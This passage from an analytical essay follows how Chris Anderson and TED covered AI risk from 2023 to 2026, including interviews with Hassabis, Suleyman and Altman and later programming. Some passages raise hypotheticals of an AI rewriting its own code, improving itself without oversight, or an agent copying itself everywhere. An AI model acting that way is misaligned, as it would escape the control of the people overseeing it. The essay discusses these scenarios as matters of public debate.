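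Other speakers were harder to place in either camp. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, stood by his old forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2028, and thought it could bring a golden age or badly destabilise society. "If I had a magic wand to slow things down, I'd use it," he said, but he had no way to do so. Brockman had told Anderson much the same in April. When several leading developers each say they would prefer to go slower but cannot, the obvious question is what would allow them to slow down together.

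Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, came closest to addressing that. She talked about unhealthy competition, in which rivals push each other into choices that none of them would make alone, and referred to the Microsoft chief executive's remark about making Google "dance". Anderson had raised the same problem with Brockman and got no answer. The Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang complained that outsiders could not audit the leading models or find out what risks the companies had assessed, and said that AI had been a far more open field when he was a student.

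The day ended without agreement, and the format did little to produce it. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who gave the only talk on medicine, was glad to hear both Ng and Tegmark but wished they had debated each other instead of speaking separately. Anderson's session at TED2023 had the same weakness. Dücker, who also attended, was more content to compare the arguments for himself.

Topol also described how strictly TED checks talks before publishing them. His talk had more than 25 references, and the fact-checkers asked for nearly every paper and would not accept preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Checks like these can catch a false claim about eye scans, but they can do little to verify a forecast that machines will or won't take control in three years.

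### Sutskever's talk and the crisis at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever also spoke that day. He predicted that an AGI doctor would know all the medical literature, cost very little and always be available, and that people would see today's healthcare the way they now see sixteenth-century dentistry. He was also leading an OpenAI project on how to control systems much smarter than people.

One month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was on the board (Mollman, 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). By 20 November, Sutskever had reversed his position. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he "deeply regrets" his part and was threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

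TED released Sutskever's talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* (2023), that same day. Its description began "Just weeks before the management shakeup at OpenAI" and presented the talk as his "optimistic case" that unprecedented collaboration would make AGI safe. On 23 November, after Altman had got his job back, TED's daily podcast carried the talk with the same introduction.

TED almost certainly timed the release deliberately. It published the talk less than five weeks after Sutskever gave it, whereas recordings of Ng and Liang from the same day were still unreleased in mid-January. Any publisher would be tempted to do the same, and TED did not take sides in the dispute. But it introduced Sutskever only as OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist and didn't mention that he had helped to remove Altman, so a viewer who didn't follow the news would have thought he wasn't involved.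 The omission matters for judging the talk because Sutskever argued in it for cooperation between rival companies, and by the time it came out he had taken part in a breakdown of trust inside his own.

Anderson's role in that release is unknown. In the January interview, he revealed that TED was replacing its tagline, "Ideas Worth Spreading", with "Ideas Change Everything". He said that people had always disagreed about which ideas deserved to spread, and that it was better to give visibility to ideas that were "certainly worth debating", since "We don't know for sure what the right stance is". He was talking about ideas in general, but applied to AI, the policy gives him a good reason to invite both Ng and Tegmark, whichever of them he agrees with.

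## Questioning laboratory leaders and handing over TED (April 2024 to December 2026)

AI again dominated TED's main conference, TED2024, in Vancouver that April, but the critics were less prominent than the year before. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reported "only brief nods to its risks" from the industry's leaders. The investor Vinod Khosla promised free medical advice and education for everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now ran Microsoft's AI business, told the audience to think of AI as a new digital species. TED was using AI to translate talks while keeping the speaker's voice and facial expressions.

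The more sober speakers came from outside the companies. Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, wanted leading developers to accept outside audits and disclose what they were working on. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked, she argued that people can govern AI effectively without fully understanding it. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, proposed something like a "right to repair" to let people find and fix flaws in AI systems. Axios mentioned no speaker who argued, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had in 2023, that AI would probably kill everyone. Anderson raised the more extreme dangers himself when he questioned Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

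### Hassabis and the race between laboratories

Anderson spent most of his conversation with Hassabis admiring DeepMind's work. In the transcript on The Singju Post, they discuss its game-playing programs and then AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. Hassabis said that working out one shape by experiment usually takes a doctoral student four or five years, so AlphaFold had saved about a billion years of work. When Hassabis described how quickly AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Anderson said this was why people were in awe of AI "and also kind of terrified by it".

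Anderson then turned to competition. Liv Boeree's talk on unhealthy competition at the first TEDAI conference had struck him, and he thought the "Moloch trap", her name for the problem, had been "shockingly in effect". ChatGPT's release had made Google rush out products, and Meta had hurried out an open-source model, which he called "arguably a reckless act in itself". "This seems terrifying to me," he said. "Is it terrifying?"

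Unlike in 2017, Anderson was speaking for himself, though his fear was about the companies' behaviour. Hassabis called the topic complicated and did not say whether he was frightened too. He said developers had been concentrating on their models' flaws and were surprised when ChatGPT showed that tens of millions of people found the models useful anyway. That usefulness may justify the early releases, but it doesn't show that companies will be careful when mistakes are more serious.

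This time Anderson pressed the point, citing a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a $100 billion computer that would use about as much power as New York City. A company that had spent that much and was losing, he said, might let its AI rewrite its own code to try to catch up over a weekend, telling itself, "Roll the dice, dammit, we have no choice." Hassabis agreed that the industry must avoid this. He thought the current competition was probably acceptable, but that laboratories would have to collaborate more as they approached AGI. He said the first AGI systems would need safe designs, ideally with mathematical guarantees, and that many kinds could flourish after that. It reassured him that most of the scientists involved knew each other well.

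An example shows why friendship may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 points if both go carefully and 1 point if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, even though both would gain more if both went carefully than if both rushed. Hassabis wanted cooperation to begin near AGI, but by then the gain from rushing alone would probably be larger, and cooperation harder to arrange.

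Anderson next raised the usual remedy, an outside authority that changes the incentives, by asking whether governments had an essential role in defining a level playing field and "what is absolutely taboo". Hassabis said they did, along with universities and civil society. Anderson did not ask what governments should forbid, or when. He said Hassabis seemed to remain optimistic, and moved on to a picture of the tree of knowledge, remarking that the Bible's story about such a tree "doesn't work out very well". At the end he assured Hassabis that the audience would be cheering him on "to accelerate in the right direction", although the two had earlier discussed reckless speed.

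### Suleyman and the digital species

In the few minutes they had after Suleyman's talk, Anderson asked what kept him up at night. Suleyman (2024) said developers should be cautious about two abilities, an AI's ability to act autonomously and its ability to improve itself without human oversight. He thought the second was five to ten years from being a serious concern. Anderson replied that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, and asked whether a problem could therefore unfold in an hour.

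Suleyman said, "No. That is really not true." He saw no evidence that anyone was near an intelligence explosion, and he thought AI would become able to replicate itself only if engineers chose to build in that ability. Anderson had had much the same exchange with Sebastian Thrun seven years earlier. He could have challenged Suleyman with the point he had put to Greg Brockman at TED2023, that larger systems develop abilities their makers did not plan. Instead, he thanked Suleyman for an inspiring vision and ended the conversation.

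Marcus, who had spoken at TED2023, wrote that Suleyman "scarcely acknowledged" the harm AI was doing or might do, even when Anderson pressed him. This criticism is fair about present harms, since Suleyman had said it was very hard to name any that a language model had caused, but less fair about future ones, since he had just listed two. Marcus called Toner's talk arguably the most sober of the day.

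The following month TED started a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, which it described as exploring a "thrilling, sometimes terrifying, future". Bilawal Sidhu, who had demonstrated three-dimensional imaging at TED2023, hosted it. The first episode was about deepfakes. In the second, according to MyPodcastData's *The TED AI Show*, Toner discussed OpenAI and regulation. This was the second platform TED had given Toner, one of Altman's best-known critics, within weeks.

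### TED2025

Anderson framed TED2025 around the question "What are humans for?", according to *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference*, a blog post by the software company InspiringApps. WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) described both hope and alarm on the programme. The speakers included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in *The AI revolution is underhyped*, and Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, in *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation*. Both recordings are in TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist and last about 26 and 15 minutes respectively.

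In the opening session, the investigative journalist Carole Cadwalladr showed the audience a talk that ChatGPT had written in her style and said she had not consented to it. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warned about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using websites and software. On 11 April, Anderson interviewed Altman on stage for 47 minutes and used the arguments of Cadwalladr, Bengio and Harris. The conversation was much harder than their 2021 podcast on optimism appears to have been.

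### Altman on artists and consent

Anderson began by showing pictures he had made with OpenAI's tools. One was a cartoon of Charlie Brown imagining himself as an AI, which Anderson thought rather profound. But he said that "at first glance this looks like IP theft", because OpenAI had no deal with the estate behind *Peanuts*. The audience applauded. In Coconote's transcript, *AI Future and Ethics*, Altman replies that people have always built on each other's creativity, and that AI will need some new economic model.

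Anderson suggested that living people should get a share of the revenue when a user names them in a request and the system draws on their work. Altman said it would be hard for a musician to work out how much of a new song came from one they heard at age 11. Anderson replied that he meant only cases where the user names someone. Altman said OpenAI's image tool already refused to imitate living artists by name, and that an opt-in scheme with payment would be worth exploring.

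Anderson was persistent on this subject and openly argued for a policy, but he missed a gap in Altman's answer. Altman's rule applied to pictures, but Cadwalladr had complained about a piece of writing in which ChatGPT had plainly imitated her.

Altman then promised a powerful open-source model, which anyone could download and adapt, and admitted that some people would use it in ways he and Anderson might not like. Anderson had called Meta's release arguably reckless a year earlier, but he did not challenge Altman on this. He asked instead whether DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with a cheap and capable model, threatened OpenAI's business.

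### Altman on safety and AI agents

Anderson asked for the scariest thing Altman had seen inside OpenAI. Altman said there had been moments of awe, but that the company was not hiding a model that was conscious or could improve itself. He did expect serious risks from future models, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improvement that led to a loss of control. When Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team and why, Altman said he didn't know the exact number and that people had different views on safety. He pointed instead to the company's track record.

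"Track record isn't the issue in a way," Anderson said. The fear was that people would "wake up one day and the world is ending", so the issue was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly when it saw danger. He had not pursued this point with Brockman in 2023. Altman agreed that a shutdown plan was important, then repeated the case for incremental deployment. He did not describe how a shutdown would work, and Anderson did not ask again.

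The two men then tried to define AGI. Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers would give 14 definitions, and it worried Anderson that a company could have a mission it couldn't define. Altman thought the exact moment AI reached AGI mattered less than how it would keep improving far beyond that point. He said ChatGPT fell short because it could not keep learning or do every job that a person does at a computer.

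Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an OpenAI agent. It impressed him, but he stopped when it asked for his credit card. He cited Bengio's warning and asked how OpenAI could release agents with effective guardrails. Altman began by saying that people could choose not to use them. Anderson answered, "I could choose, but someone else might."

Altman agreed, and called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced". He argued that safety and commercial success were converging, because nobody would use an agent that might empty their bank account. That argument covers harm to the customer, but Anderson next described a customer who might be satisfied with a harmful agent: someone who sends one out to spread hatred of some group, after which the agent decides to copy itself everywhere. When Anderson asked for red lines, Altman referred him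 to OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for testing dangerous abilities before release, and Anderson did not ask where the lines were.

Altman then said he could tell that Anderson was not a big fan of AI. "Actually, on the contrary, I use it every day," said Anderson. "I'm awed by it." He said he would not want to live at any other time. But he objected to dividing people into two camps, and thought everyone should hold "a passionate belief in the possibility" without being seduced by it, since "things could go horribly wrong". His answer is consistent with his having signed the Statement on AI Risk, but he did not say how likely he thought the worst outcomes were.

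Altman called the public's anxiety "totally rational" but said that AI was going to happen regardless, like a discovery in physics. Anderson reminded him that Altman had once asked the US Senate for an agency to license advanced AI. Altman said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought this was quite the right policy, though he still wanted outside safety tests for the most advanced models. Anderson responded with a remark about the double meaning of "agency". He missed an opportunity to press Altman, who had just withdrawn his best-known proposal for regulating his own company and given almost no reason.

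### Moral authority and the ring of power

Anderson had asked an OpenAI model for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman. After two minutes it suggested asking "who granted you (or anyone) the moral authority" to reshape the destiny of the species, and how Altman was personally accountable if he was wrong. Altman noted that Anderson had been asking versions of this for half an hour, and asked how Anderson would answer it.

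Anderson told Altman, "I don't know. I am puzzled by you." He said Altman could be seen as a visionary who had done the impossible, or as someone who had abandoned OpenAI's open, nonprofit beginnings for the allure of power and lost key people on the way. He asked what core values could give the world confidence in him. Altman answered mainly with the company's goals. He said OpenAI had not originally expected to need a company, and that its tactics had changed as it learned how much capital the work required, but its mission had not. The question about moral authority remained unanswered, and Anderson had made it easier to avoid by asking about values instead.

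Anderson then showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever holds it. Elon Musk had accused Altman of succumbing to it, and Anderson said the charge could also apply to Musk. Altman asked how he compared with other powerful chief executives, and Anderson complimented him on his manners. Altman then asked what he had done that looked corrupt.

Anderson brought up OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure, which could make Altman "fabulously wealthy", but added that he did not think money was Altman's motive. His own worry was that competition "makes it impossible to develop at the right pace". He had raised the same concern with Hassabis, and it is probably his most consistent view about AI companies. Unfortunately, he finished by asking what having so much power felt like. Altman said it felt "shockingly, the same as before", and did not address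 the pace.

Next, Anderson asked Altman whether he would press a button that would probably give Altman's baby son a wonderful life but had a ten percent chance of destroying him. Altman said he would not, and that he didn't feel his work was like pressing it. People who think AI carries similar odds disagree with him on this important point, so the natural follow-up was to ask what odds he would give. Anderson did not ask, and he had not asked Brockman for his odds after the Pandora's box question either.

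### The proposal for a summit

Harris had argued that week that AI companies race because they all believe the race is inevitable. Anderson put this to Altman and asked whether there was any way to agree to slow down a bit. Altman said that developers often delayed releases for safety, that all of them cared about it, and that most of them communicated with each other, with one exception. Anderson asked who the exception was, but Altman wouldn't say.

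Anderson replied with the most specific proposal he is known to have made about AI risk. He said that if the problem is a shared belief, the solution is to bring people together to reach a different agreement. He asked whether Altman would attend, and urge his colleagues to attend, a small summit where leading ethicists, technologists and rival developers would set "agreed safety lines" for the whole world.

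Altman replied, "Of course," but said he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted. He disliked small elite summits, and said AI could now talk to everyone and learn what people collectively valued. The audience applauded. Anderson objected that hundreds of millions of people acting together often cause things none of them foresaw. Altman said the same was true of 100 people in a room, and hoped AI would make everyone wiser.

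Altman had a point about legitimacy, since nobody elects the guests at a summit. But his example was the rules for generating images, where OpenAI had relaxed its guardrails after hearing from users. A company can make that kind of change on its own. Anderson was asking how rivals could all slow down at once, and a survey of ChatGPT's users would not bind Google or DeepSeek. Anderson's plan was also modest, a voluntary meeting with no treaty or inspections of the kind he had favoured for synthetic biology in 2019.

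### How searching was the interview?

TED's description of *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025) calls the conversation "probing", as would be expected from its publisher. A blogger who admired Altman had a similar view. *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025* describes Altman as "hermetic" on many important subjects and often annoyed by the "more spicy questions", particularly the one about his core values.

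The interview could be called soft, since Anderson cleared Altman of greed unprompted and twice accepted a mention of the preparedness framework as an answer. The button that might kill a baby, and the charges he attributed to "some people", could also make it seem unfair to Altman. On the whole Anderson was tougher than he had been with Brockman, mainly because he objected when Altman relied on his own track record. He again ended warmly, telling Altman that everyone there would be "cheering you on to do the right thing".

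TED Radio Hour's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios* later reused part of the interview. The programme's summary mentions Altman's reasons for thinking the rewards outweigh the risks but leaves out Anderson's objections.

### Sal Khan takes over

On 15 October 2025 TED (2025) announced that Sal Khan would join its board as "vision steward" and that Logan McClure Davda would become chief executive. TED had spent nine months searching for new leaders after Anderson decided to step back. Khan founded Khan Academy, the online school whose AI tutor he presented at TED2023. Anderson said that Khan had shown how technology and learning can serve humanity "without losing integrity or heart" (Good Good Good, *TED announces new leadership*, 2025).

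The appointment suggests that Anderson and TED's board were hopeful about AI in education. It reveals little about their view of extinction, since a person can build a good AI tutor and still fear superintelligence. It also ties TED's leadership more closely to the industry that its speakers assess. Jones, in *We're way past peak TED Talk*, expected TED to move further into educational technology, and it soon did. At TED2026, Khan Academy, TED and the testing organisation ETS announced a joint venture in higher education, which Khan Academy's *Introducing the Khan TED Institute, a New Approach to Higher Education* (2026) presented partly as a response to AI's effect on work.

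Anderson has made few known statements about AI since the Altman interview. The fullest is in eNCA's *Exiting TED leader clings to tech optimism*, an AFP interview from the period of the handover. He called social media "the single biggest contributor to our dysfunction" and blamed business models that profit from keeping people frightened. He was more positive about AI, though cautiously. Speaking about education, he said that "you could argue" AI brings out the best in people when "used right". The published article does not mention extinction or the race between laboratories.

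### TED2026

TED2026 took place in Vancouver from 13 to 17 April under the theme "All of Us". Anderson was still one of the hosts, but guest curators, including Khan and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, chose some of the talks. The programme is therefore weaker evidence of Anderson's judgement than TED2023's was.

Jobs had received little attention in 2023 but were now a major subject. TED's report on the second day, *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), describes a warning from the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs to AI and that the country has no coordinated response. Anderson hosted the final session on the last day with Khan and TED's Helen Walters. That same day, the broadcaster Van Jones predicted mass unrest if people could not adapt as fast as the technology changed. TED's *Au revoir* (2026) reports that Jones wanted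 to pair AI insiders with people who live close to the problems.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked companies to prove that AI is safe before giving it to children. Incremental deployment does not put that burden of proof on developers before release. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix argued that people should merge with AI because it would otherwise replace them. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who had joined the board of the AI company Anthropic, talked about using AI in education.

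Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, spoke enthusiastically on stage about AI agents, which had worried Bengio and Anderson a year earlier. He recalled watching an agent he had built improvise a way to translate speech in nine seconds, although he had never programmed it to do so. Translating speech is harmless and far from self-replication, but the story is a small counterexample to Suleyman's assurance to Anderson in 2024 that dangerous abilities would appear only if engineers deliberately designed them. TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) connected Steinberger's story with the question of whether AI could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that it could not. In its reports on those three days, TED described no talk mainly about human extinction.
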